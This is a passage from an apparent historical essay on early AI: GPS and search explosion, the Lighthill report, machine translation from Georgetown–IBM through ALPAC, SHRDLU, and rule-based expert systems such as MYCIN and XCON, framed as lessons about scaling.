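| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swapped them |
| (Q or P) and R | None | Stopped |

GPS dropped the second operator because it works only on an "or". To use it, GPS would first have had to turn the "if" into an "or", which was the difference it was trying to remove. GPS rejected any subgoal that was no easier than the goal it served, which kept it from looping. The third operator produced "not not-P or Q", and the double negative cancelled. The solution took 16 goals.

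GPS could also prove the trigonometric identity (tan *x* + cot *x*) sin *x* cos *x* = 1, which took 33 goals. In four of these, it tried to combine terms and changed nothing. A student who knows to turn everything into sines and cosines avoids most of the detours. Newell, Shaw and Simon said that GPS would need to learn such rules for each subject, and that beyond a certain point most of its effort should go into discovering them. The only learning method they could offer, which they called narrow, was a way for GPS to work out which operators affect which differences.

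This makes GPS an awkward example of a scaling bet. Its makers expected the framework to last and to handle more subjects as people added descriptions, goals and methods. But they also expected the program to find its own specialised rules, and they didn't know how.

### The test of generality

Moving from logic to trigonometry already took some work by hand, because the programmers had to supply new objects and operators. They built the rules about the order and grouping of terms into the algebra itself, whereas in logic these rules had been explicit operators. They also replaced the simple table of connections with a test that compared each operator's result with the current expression. The problem-solving core stayed the same, as its makers claimed, but describing a subject required programming.

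In *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969), George Ernst and Newell tested how general the program was. They got it to solve eleven kinds of problem, including integration, proving theorems in a richer logic, the Tower of Hanoi, measuring water with jugs, ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, parsing sentences, and continuing a series of letters. No earlier program had covered such a range. But the problems were mostly small puzzles, and Ernst and Newell had to specify the objects, operators and differences for each type.

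The Tower of Hanoi shows how much of the solution such a description can contain. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Suppose each disk on the wrong peg counts as a difference, and the largest disk is ranked as the hardest. GPS first tries to move the largest disk. It can't, because other disks are in the way, so its next goal is to get them all onto the spare peg, which is the same puzzle with one disk fewer. Repeating this gives the shortest solution with almost no search. Most of the insight is in the ranking, which people supplied. If the smallest disk were ranked first, GPS would put it on the target peg at once and then have to move it away again.

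Other puzzles fit the method less well. With three missionaries, three cannibals and a boat that holds two, the shortest solution takes eleven crossings. Four people are across after the fifth, and the sixth has to bring two of them back. A rule that prefers progress toward the goal is misleading at that step, and the solver has to resort to trying alternatives.

Ernst and Newell aimed for more kinds of problem rather than harder ones, and concluded that the two aims conflicted. A representation, or way of writing down problems, has to be broad enough to express many subjects, but the broader it is, the harder it becomes for general methods to find differences and apply operators in it. HOPL, an online encyclopedia of programming languages, lists an earlier paper of theirs, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*.

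### The combinatorial explosion

The main difficulty with search is that the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the solution, which is easy to miss in small puzzles. With *b* choices at each step, there are *b*^*d* possible paths of *d* steps, or 10^20 for ten choices and twenty steps. A computer that checked a billion paths per second would need about 3,200 years to try them all.

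More compute helps very little. With 10 options at each step, a machine 1,000 times faster can check 10^23 paths in the time the slower one takes to check 10^20, so it can search 23 steps instead of 20. If compute doubles every two years, a 1,000-fold increase takes about twenty years, so the longest problem a machine can solve grows by about one step every seven years. With *b* options at each step, multiplying compute by *K* adds log *K* / log *b* steps.

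Heuristics attack *b*. They tell the program to ignore most of the choices at each step, which helps far more than speed does:

| Choices left at each step | Paths for a 20-step solution | Steps that 10^20 paths cover | Extra steps from 1,000 times more compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10^20 | 20 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 × 10^16 | about 24 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 billion | about 42 | 6.3 |
| 2 | about 1 million | about 66 | 10 |

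A heuristic that cuts the choices at each step from 10 to 3 reduces an impractical 20-step search to a few seconds on the same machine, which checks a billion possibilities a second. But the search still grows exponentially, and at 42 steps it takes as long as the 20-step search did without the heuristic. With a weak heuristic that leaves 7 choices, it takes that long at only about 24 steps.

Heuristics can also throw away the right choice. One that keeps the right choice 95% of the time at each step will keep it through all 20 steps only about 36% of the time. To be safe, the program has to ignore fewer choices, which raises *b* again. A heuristic based on detailed knowledge of the subject can rule out many choices and rarely be wrong. A general heuristic can use only what all subjects have in common, such as the idea that an expression that looks more like the target is probably closer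 to it, so it must either leave many choices open or make many mistakes.

Newell, Shaw and Simon described problem solving as a battle between methods of selection and an exponentially growing space of possibilities. They also had a general method for reducing the search, called planning, in which GPS dropped some details of a problem, solved the simpler version and used that solution as an outline. With ten choices at each step, an outline that splits a 20-step problem into four stages of five steps cuts the search from 10^20 paths to 4 × 10^5. This works only if the outline is right. In their own logic example, GPS's first plan failed when it filled in the details, and the second succeeded. A good outline depends on which details are safe to ignore, and the programmers had made that choice for logic.

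Theorem proving, another general method, had the same difficulty. Theorem-proving programs of the 1960s took facts as statements in formal logic and searched for a proof that a solution existed. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) used one such program, QA3, to solve the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle about a monkey reaching bananas, and to write simple programs. Green too discussed several ways of representing problems, so even with a language as general as logic, a person still had to decide how to state the problem.

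### Lighthill's report and the replies

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh wanted to buy an American computer. The Council asked for an outsider's opinion from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, who spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that he called building robots. He thought the first two had achieved something, though less than researchers had hoped, and that the bridge had failed.

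He singled out one general cause of the disappointments, the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The arithmetic above shows the same effect, which is an argument against scaling search. He found general problem-solving programs consistently disappointing on actual problems. In his view, the programs that worked were those whose makers had put in a great deal of detailed knowledge. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. He thought people supplied the intelligence in such programs, while the computer contributed speed and reliability. A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

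Some of the researchers Lighthill criticized were still making large claims. He reported letters from respected scientists who thought that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

The Council published replies alongside the report. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and used heuristics to deal with it. He saw nothing wrong with people supplying the heuristics, because learning how to express knowledge so that a program can use it was part of the science. He said nobody could yet know whether heuristics would be enough for very large stores of knowledge, and he thought Lighthill's doubts were close to an act of faith. But he conceded that no solution was in sight to the problem of getting a program to create its own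 heuristics, which the makers of GPS had said thirteen years earlier that GPS would have to do.

Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill, but noted at least one general principle of search, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael. It concerns a search that always extends the path with the lowest total of length so far and estimated length remaining. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete path the search settles on is the shortest. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is a safe estimate, since no road can be shorter. The theorem holds for any subject, but the estimate has to come from knowledge of the subject being searched, which is close to Lighthill's point.

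Michie objected that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their views, though Lighthill had read their work and listed their names. Michie had an obvious interest, since he also argued in his reply for the American computer, but Lighthill too described his survey modestly.

John McCarthy, writing from outside Britain, criticised Lighthill's report in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974). He said that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He complained that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main purpose, which was to study the structure of information and of problem solving for its own sake. But he regretted that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general heuristics for theorem proving. He also wrote that from time to time somebody invents a general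 scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once the machine has a person's specific knowledge. The belief that GPS was such a scheme had led to published predictions, and its inventors "were mistaken". He expected that one of these schemes would probably prove adequate in the end, and asked inventors to be more guarded until then.

The replies show that Lighthill was wrong to suggest that researchers had overlooked the combinatorial explosion. They do much less to answer his claim that it had made the general programs fail, which McCarthy more or less accepted. Lighthill correctly expected that nobody would build a general-purpose intelligence in the twentieth century. But he also judged by the methods of 1972 that machine recognition of handwriting appeared completely out of reach, and by the 1990s neural networks trained on examples were reading handwritten cheques for banks.

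According to an introduction to the archived copy, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among Britain's academic establishment, including its funders, that lasted almost a decade.

### Search costs and encoding costs

Lighthill treated the combinatorial explosion and the need for human knowledge as parts of one failure, but scaling affects them differently. Each large increase in compute lets a program search only a few steps deeper, and no increase reduces the work of describing each subject to the program.

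With unlimited speed, GPS in 1960 could have solved any correctly described puzzle, however long the solution, but it could not have worked out how to take a child to nursery school. Nobody had written down the objects, operators and differences for cars, batteries, repair shops and telephones, or everything that can go wrong with them. Each step in the parent's chain of reasoning looks easy only because the reader already knows what a car or a telephone is for.

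A better description of a problem can also greatly reduce search. In one puzzle, two opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and the remaining 62 squares must be covered with 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. A program that tries arrangements must go through a huge number to establish that none works. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, no arrangement can work. A program whose description omits colour can only search, and GPS had no way to add a useful feature that its description lacked.

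Both problems are manageable where the rules are exact and one description covers many problems. Search has done very well in such fields since 1973. One example besides chess is deciding whether any assignment of yes or no to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* possible assignments. Programs from the 1990s onward greatly reduce how many they have to check. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the program works out which of them caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination in the rest of the search. Engineers now routinely use these programs to check the designs of computer chips.

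In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to test whether the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of one colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². There are more than 10^2,300 colourings, but the program proved in about two days, on 800 processor cores, that none works. Adding compute helped because decades of new ideas had already removed nearly all of the search, and because the whole problem can be stated in a sentence.

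Automatic theorem proving also had a success of the kind its pioneers had hoped for. In 1996 a program by William McCune searched for about eight days and proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. McCune could state the problem to the program in a few equations.

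## Machine translation and toy worlds, 1954–1974

Nobody can state the meaning of a page of Russian in a few equations, as McCune could with the Robbins conjecture. Two famous programs nevertheless seemed to show that computers could handle ordinary language. One translated Russian sentences in 1954, and the other, finished in 1970, discussed toy blocks in English. Both worked well within their limits, and many people expected them to keep working as the limits widened.

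### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954 an IBM 701 computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the machine printed a translation every six or seven seconds. Leon Dostert, who directed Georgetown University's Institute of Languages and Linguistics, had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced. He thought a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. Paul Garvin, a linguist at the institute, devised the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program.

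The dictionary had 250 entries, which were Russian words, stems and endings. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three number codes. Six rules told the program when to swap two words, which equivalent to print and when to print nothing. To choose between equivalents, it looked at the codes on a neighbouring entry:

| Russian entry | English equivalents | What settled the choice |
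| --- | --- | --- |
| *ugl-* | coal, angle | The ending that followed |
| *o* | about, of | The word before, such as "science" (of) |
| *stroyatsya* | are constructed, line up | The word before: "roads" or "houses" (are constructed), "troops" (line up) |
| *yavlyayetsya* | appears, constitutes | The word before: "Vladimir" (appears), "law" (constitutes) |

In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins used the surviving dictionary entries to show how closely they fitted the sentences. Dostert and Garvin chose mostly short statements about chemistry, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and added about a dozen on other subjects. They included no questions, negatives or compound sentences. Russian has no words for "a" and "the", so Garvin entered both "quality" and "the quality" as translations of one word and set the codes to print the right one in these sentences. He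 coded "Vladimir" to select "appears" because one sentence had Vladimir appearing for work late in the morning.

Such codes get harder to assign as a dictionary grows. Each entry had room for only one code of the kind that the last three rows of the table depend on. The code on "troops" that selected "line up" would therefore also have selected "of" whenever "troops" came before *o*, whether or not that was right. Garvin could find codes that suited every sentence when only a few words were ambiguous, but with thousands of ambiguous words, the single code on each word would have had to produce the right choice in many unrelated cases.

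The program did produce the translations shown in the demonstration, and Hutchins thinks a bigger dictionary would have let it translate many more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns. But he concludes that it could never have been extended to other subjects, because Garvin had made the dictionary entries for those subjects specifically for the demonstration.

In IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, Dostert admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he predicted that machine translation in important fields might be "an accomplished fact" in "five, perhaps three years". He estimated that scientific and technical literature might need as many as a hundred rules. According to the release, the original six would remain basic however many were added. Newspapers also reported his guess that 100 rules would be enough for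 20,000 words. Dostert was clearly betting on scaling, though for translation and not for general intelligence. He named two inputs, rules and words, and said roughly how far each had to grow, but he had no measurements to support the figures.

Dostert also compared the demonstration to Kitty Hawk, where the Wright brothers first flew. The demonstration attracted money, as he had hoped. The Central Intelligence Agency gave his new group about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. The group examined the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. By 1957 four teams at Georgetown were trying four other methods.

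### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued that the whole field was pursuing an unattainable goal. He was a philosopher and logician who in 1951, at MIT, became the first person with a paid post in machine translation research. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." A "pen" can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and any reader knows that this one is a playpen.

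The reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here because a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Neither the sentence nor the rest of the story mentions sizes, and a dictionary of 1960 would not have helped, since it listed both meanings without saying when each applies. More of the surrounding text would not help either. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that looking at enough of the words around an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text, but that this does not make it true of a machine. A program that picks the meaning associated with nearby words may get "The pen was in the inkstand" right, but it will then wrongly choose the same meaning in "The inkstand was in the pen".

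Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the knowledge as well. He called this "utterly chimerical" because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

This reply is weaker than the example. As Bar-Hillel said himself, people don't store the facts about nine and ten chairs but work them out when needed, and a machine could do the same. He still objected that nobody had seriously proposed how a machine could make such inferences in the same situations as a person. That was fair in 1960, but it doesn't support his claim that no "imaginable" program could interpret the sentence. Researchers later tried to write the encyclopedia by hand in the Cyc project, and language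 models trained on very large amounts of text now usually get such sentences right. The example shows that more dictionary entries and more context would not have been enough for the methods people were using.

Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how common such sentences were, and he was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if any appeared, a translation as good as a qualified translator's would require a human editor. He wanted researchers to accept this and build partly automated systems, whose principles were already well understood.

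Bar-Hillel also explained why the field's progress looked better than it was. Suppose the ambiguous words in a twenty-word Russian sentence allow 40,000 possible translations, and a program settles all but four of the words, which have three possible translations each. The program has eliminated 99.8% of the possible translations, leaving 81, but the four remaining words may be the ones that require knowledge of the world. Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80% fallacy" from three earlier authors for the belief that the last fifth of a job will take a quarter of the effort already spent. He expected it to take many times as much, with a few per cent remaining out of reach.

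Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself in a small but apparently growing minority who thought machine translation would not get much further without a radical change of approach. They believed that even with all the progress in computers, programming and linguistics, fully automatic translation would never come close to a qualified translator's work. Oettinger (1963), who had worked on machine translation at Harvard, broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel's critique.

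### The ALPAC report

In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies funding machine translation. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had asked Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait. Oettinger was also a member.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as going from a machine-readable text to a useful translation without human translating or editing. By that standard, the committee found that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine and that there was no immediate prospect of it. When the Georgetown group tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to edit the output, and the process cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary translation.

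The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. A system that was essentially Georgetown's translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets", and the Air Force's translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". In another study, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

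ALPAC also put the 1954 sentences next to the new output, observed that the old ones were easier to read, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins criticises the committee for overlooking that Dostert's group had designed the 1954 system for a small range of sentences. This is a little unfair, since the committee did describe them as "simple, or selected, text". The comparison shows that the 1954 results were little guide to how a machine would do on an article its programmers had not chosen, but it doesn't show that translation had got worse.

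Much of the committee's case was economic and would have held even if the machines had been somewhat better. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. The government's Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per thousand English words and in an average month used only about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation research in ten years, compared with about $13 million a year on translation itself. Still, the Air Force system was processing about 100,000 Russian words every working day, so some people were evidently using edited machine output. Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible someday but required basic knowledge nobody had yet.

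According to Hutchins (1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years. Writing in *Science* soon after the report came out, Nelson (1967) found that only a few American institutions still had projects running.

### SHRDLU and the blocks world

One way to give a computer knowledge of the things that sentences describe is to pick a world so small that a programmer can describe all of it. Terry Winograd did this at MIT between 1968 and 1970. His *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* describes SHRDLU, a program that answered questions, carried out commands and took in new information in ordinary English. Its world was a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and a simulated arm that could move them. According to *Winograd's SHRDLU*, a course summary, he believed that researchers had to study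 grammar, meaning and reasoning together, and could best test their ideas by getting a computer to understand English about a single subject.

The command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" shows how the parts of the program worked together:

1. Parsing. The grammar looked for a phrase that named the thing to move. This could be "the blue pyramid on the block", or just "the blue pyramid".
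2. Checking the meaning. Before parsing the rest, the program searched its model of the table for a blue pyramid that was standing on a block. If it found none, it dropped that reading and treated "on the block in the box" as the destination.
3. Planning. To put one object on another, the program needed free space on the second object and nothing on top of the first. If something was in the way, moving it became a new goal, which could lead to others.
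4. Remembering. The program stored each goal with the goal that it served. When a user asked why it had moved a block, it reported the next goal up, and if there was none, it replied that the user had asked it to.

SHRDLU could also work out what "it" referred to, count objects, say when it had done something and learn new words that the user defined using old ones, such as "steeple" for a stack with two green cubes and a pyramid.

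The second step resembles how readers interpret "The box was in the pen". To choose between two readings of a sentence, the program used facts about objects that the sentence didn't state. Winograd had given it something like Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia, but only for a world with one table.

The small world made this possible. The program had a complete and correct list of every object, so if it searched for a red pyramid and found none, it could safely answer that there wasn't one. A person who can't find a pen in a house can't be sure there isn't one. Every word also had an exact meaning that Winograd could write as a short program. "On" meant that one object rested on another, and the program never had to handle a lamp being on or a book being on sale.

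Minsky and Papert expected such programs to be more than demonstrations. In 1970 they proposed to spend much of their laboratory's effort on building a collection of "micro-worlds". They knew these were unrealistic, and compared them to fairylands about which almost every statement would be false in the real world. This approach has a good precedent in physics, where students learn about sliding objects without friction before adding it. But friction adds one more force to equations that otherwise stay the same, and it was not obvious that shops, families or birthdays could be added to the blocks world in the same way.

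SHRDLU's use of the word "own" suggests that scaling the program up would not have produced general intelligence. A user could tell the program that he owned certain blocks, and it could answer questions about which ones. Herbert Simon later pointed out that the program only attached a label to those blocks. It had no information about how people come to own things, or about the difference between moving one's own property and moving someone else's.

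At about the same time, Eugene Charniak, another MIT student, was trying to write a program that understood children's stories. In one, Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Her friend tells her not to, because Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. "It" means the new kite, but a reader can tell only by knowing about presents, shops, and why a child might not want two kites. A complete description of a table would not supply that knowledge. Separate worlds would also need rules for how they affect one another, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 for ten worlds to 4,950 for a hundred.

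Winograd himself became one of the harshest critics of this kind of work. By the mid-1970s he was writing that programs of SHRDLU's generation were too literal and could handle only an artificially formal conversation about a tightly specified subject. In a 1991 interview he said that he had worked through the famous sample dialogue very carefully, line by line. Questions close to those in the dialogue would probably have worked, he said, but he had never tried to make the program usable by strangers. He said he had been under pressure to produce something he could demonstrate.

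### When an early success is evidence

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the mistake in these cases the first-step fallacy and credited Bar-Hillel with identifying it. It means taking an early success as evidence that continuing in the same way will reach the final goal. Bar-Hillel thought the step from being unable to do something to doing it a little is much smaller than the next step, to doing it well. Dreyfus compared the fallacy to climbing a hill and feeling sure that one will reach the sky by going on.

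As a general rule, this goes too far. Every method that eventually succeeded had a first success, and it would be odd if such successes told us nothing. How much they tell us depends on how easily a method with no future could have produced them. Suppose someone in 1954 thought that the Georgetown method had a 20% chance of growing into a general translator. If a dead-end method was 90% as likely to pass the demonstration as a sound one, passing should have raised that only to about 22%. Since Dostert and Garvin chose the sentences and then fitted the dictionary to them, this is roughly the situation they were in. If outsiders had picked the sentences and a dead-end method had been only a twentieth as likely to pass, the chance should have risen to about 83%. (The percentages are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on them.)

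Dostert's comparison with Kitty Hawk is useful because extrapolating from the Wrights' flights would have been reasonable. On 17 December 1903 their first flight covered 120 feet and their fourth covered 852. By October 1905 they were flying 24 miles. There were several measurements of distance, which was what people wanted to increase, and longer flights relied on the same principles of lift and control as shorter ones. An engineer in 1905 could sensibly have predicted flights of hundreds of miles, but not a flight to the moon, because wings and propellers don't work without air.

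The 1954 demonstration showed no trend and gave no reason to think the problem would stay the same. Dostert's group could have looked for a trend by doubling the dictionary several times and recording each time how much of a text chosen by someone else the system translated correctly. A rising curve would have been real evidence, though it could still have levelled off at sentences that require knowledge of the world.

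A trend alone can't rule out such a change in the problem, so it also helps to ask whether the information a method uses is enough to settle the harder cases. In "The box was in the pen", the neighbouring words don't show what "pen" means, and Bar-Hillel could see this without waiting for a larger dictionary. Like Minsky and Papert's proofs about perceptrons, his argument can show that a particular method will fail, but it is little help in predicting what people may invent next.

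Pierce thought that larger experiments would remedy the problem of misleading demonstrations. In a statement accompanying the ALPAC report, he wrote that work with miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive", and that researchers could tackle the real problems only with a grammar, dictionary and collection of text above a certain size. He recommended that the government spend $2.5 to $3 million a year on such research, divided among four or five centres.

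## Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project, 1975–1992

Pierce wanted to get beyond toy demonstrations by building much larger models of language. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues instead chose narrow but real subjects and gave a program as much specialist knowledge as they could. DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill had praised, was the first of these expert systems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that such programs often succeeded because of their narrow focus.

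In 1977 Feigenbaum argued that a program's power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and much less from the strength and generality of its reasoning method. This became known as the knowledge principle. It reversed the priorities of GPS, whose makers had worked on the reasoning and left the knowledge to whoever described the subject. Many expert systems stored their knowledge as separate rules, so researchers could also count it. From there it was easy to expect that enough rules would produce general intelligence, although Feigenbaum's evidence came from programs that each did one job and didn't show that many specialities would add up to general ability.

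### How a rule-based system reasons

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics. It had about 500 rules. One of them was roughly: if the organism is gram-positive (it turns purple in a standard laboratory test), is round and grows in chains, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is streptococcus. Suppose a doctor has found an unknown organism in a patient's blood. The program uses the rule as follows:

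1. The goal is to identify the organism, so MYCIN collects every rule with a conclusion about identity, including this one.
2. It checks the conditions one at a time. If other rules can establish a condition, it tries them, and otherwise it prompts the doctor.
3. The doctor enters that the organism is certainly gram-positive and round, but gives only 0.8 for its growing in chains.
4. The rule fires, because every condition is certain enough (above 0.2). MYCIN multiplies the rule's strength by the certainty of the weakest condition, 0.7 × 0.8, and records streptococcus at 0.56.
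5. Suppose a second rule supports streptococcus at 0.4. MYCIN closes that fraction of the remaining gap to 1, so the new value is 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.74.

Researchers call this backward chaining, because the program works back from a goal to the facts that would establish it. The procedure contains no medical knowledge. In principle, a programmer could replace the medical rules with rules about engines, or add a rule without changing the rest of the program.

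In a 1979 test, eight specialists judged treatments that MYCIN and human prescribers had chosen for ten meningitis patients, without knowing who had chosen which. They approved of 65% of MYCIN's treatments, a higher share than for any of the human prescribers. But Bobrow and colleagues called MYCIN a shallow system, because it had no model of the body, of how diseases cause symptoms or of why treatments work. The 0.7 in the streptococcus rule was a specialist's judgement, and the program had no way to derive or check it.

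### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of its VAX computers, so most orders were one of a kind. A typical machine had about 90 components, and somebody had to check that the order was complete and work out where everything went. Three attempts to automate this with ordinary software had failed. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how his group at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program for the job. The group called it R1, and DEC renamed it XCON.

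R1 worked forward from the order. On each cycle it compared its rules with a description of the partly configured machine and applied one whose conditions held. This changed the description, and therefore which rules could apply next. If two rules fitted and one had all the other's conditions plus others, R1 applied the more detailed one, on the assumption that somebody had written it for that special case.

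Configuring an order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each, which makes roughly 10^477 possible sequences. McDermott had expected R1 to propose arrangements, test them and reject the bad ones, but he found that it never had to backtrack if its rules contained enough knowledge to choose correctly at each step. Knowledge had almost completely removed the combinatorial explosion in this task, as the knowledge principle would suggest. It helped that the parts could always be placed in an order that made backtracking unnecessary, which is not true of every problem.

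The first version of R1, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. DEC then had six experts check R1's work on the 50 most recent orders, and they found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix.

This was a much fairer test than the Georgetown demonstration, since customers had chosen the orders, but it was still misleading. People at DEC expected R1 to configure at least 90% of orders correctly before long, but from May to December 1980 the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly a fifth of the reports arose because the person reporting was confused, and others concerned errors in the component data or the order. Even so, McDermott concluded that R1 was still a very inexperienced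 configurer when it passed its test, because it had met only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

DEC kept improving the program, and Bobrow and colleagues reported that by 1986 it configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders. A textbook quoted by Muehlhauser put the savings at $40 million a year by then, while a Middlesex University teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, gives $25 million. Developing the program after the prototype took more than 50 person-years, which would have cost about $5 million at an assumed $100,000 per person-year, far less than either estimate of the savings.

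### Why each added rule cost more

The record of XCON's growth is unusually good. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, described DEC's experience from inside the company, and Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, studied whether a new rule language would make the program easier to maintain. Together with the earlier accounts, they give these counts:

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
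| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1979 | about 250 | Demonstration on simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Special cases added |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten from scratch |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New abilities and missing knowledge added |
| About 1983 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States |
| 1986 | about 3,500 | VAX and the more complicated PDP-11 family |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

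The general trend is clear, but the last two counts are hard to reconcile unless the program nearly doubled in a year. The 1986 count may have been out of date when published, or the rules may have been counted differently.

The first 750 rules took less than one person-year. Expanding the program to about 3,500 rules took more than 50 person-years, or roughly one for every 55 rules added, which is more than ten times as much work per rule. The comparison overstates the work of writing a rule, because the later work included correcting old rules, collecting component data and making the program faster. But building a larger program required that work too.

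Part of the cost arose because DEC kept changing its products. Of the first 2,500 rules added to the original system, Bobrow and colleagues attributed about 35% to new types of computer and about 15% to widening the task to include work such as laying out cables. Most of the rest refined what the program already did.

Adding a rule to R1 could also silently override another that had worked for years, because the system preferred the more detailed rule. With 250 rules, there are about 31,000 pairs that might interact, and with 6,200 there are 19 million. Most pairs never interacted because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, but a maintainer still had to know the existing rules within a subtask.

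By McDermott's account, R1 gained several unplanned abilities in 1980 with almost no change to the existing rules, and he took this as support for the claim that rule-based programs can grow piece by piece. But he and three colleagues had also rewritten its 750 rules in a better language and needed only about 500. About 150 of the rules saved came from removing redundancy, generalising and simplifying. He thought that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to make a program convoluted, and that R1 would probably need rewriting more than once. By 1987 DEC was writing a successor in another language, RIME. Soloway reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

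In a simple model, the need to revise existing rules limits a program's growth. Suppose a team can write or revise *W* rules a year, and a fraction *f* of the existing *N* rules needs changing each year. The team then adds *W* − *fN* rules a year, and the program stops growing when *N* reaches *W*/*f*. If *f* is one half, the program can never be larger than what the team can write in two years. XCON at 6,200 rules needed about 3,100 changes a year, four times the number of rules in the program DEC tested in 1979. Doubling XCON would have required permanently doubling the maintenance staff, even if each change stayed as easy as before.

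Those people were scarce. DEC planned a group of twelve for R1's first year. Five of them would maintain and develop the rules, and they needed about three months to become proficient in the language. Polit thought maintenance probably cost more than any other stage of an expert system. When DEC took on XSEL, a program that helped salespeople choose components, the people who maintained XCON had no time for it, so DEC had to train others. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

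### Getting knowledge out of experts

Staff could write only what experts told them, and experts could not simply recite what they knew. McDermott found that the experts supplied missing knowledge only when they saw R1 make a mistake. They then explained what was wrong and often mentioned several related rules. For two subtasks, the experts swore they had told him everything, so the group wrote fixed procedures instead of rules. The experts were wrong, and the group later had to replace the procedures.

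Some of the missing knowledge was about how the factory worked rather than about computers. R1 automatically added any parts that an incomplete order lacked, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made it less useful. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and nobody had thought to tell the programmers that the factory assembled what it could of these while somebody asked the customer about the rest.

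Experts also differ in what they know. Bobrow and colleagues described a project at Xerox to help engineers design the parts of copiers that move paper. Some engineers could produce plausible designs but couldn't analyse whether they would work, while others mostly analysed other people's designs. Some knew only the standard approaches. No single engineer had all the knowledge the project needed.

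Researchers called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that two problems were holding expert systems back: this bottleneck and brittleness, meaning failure on problems that a program's builders had not foreseen. They quoted John McCarthy's complaint that expert systems are hard to extend beyond their original scope and "usually do not recognize their own limitations".

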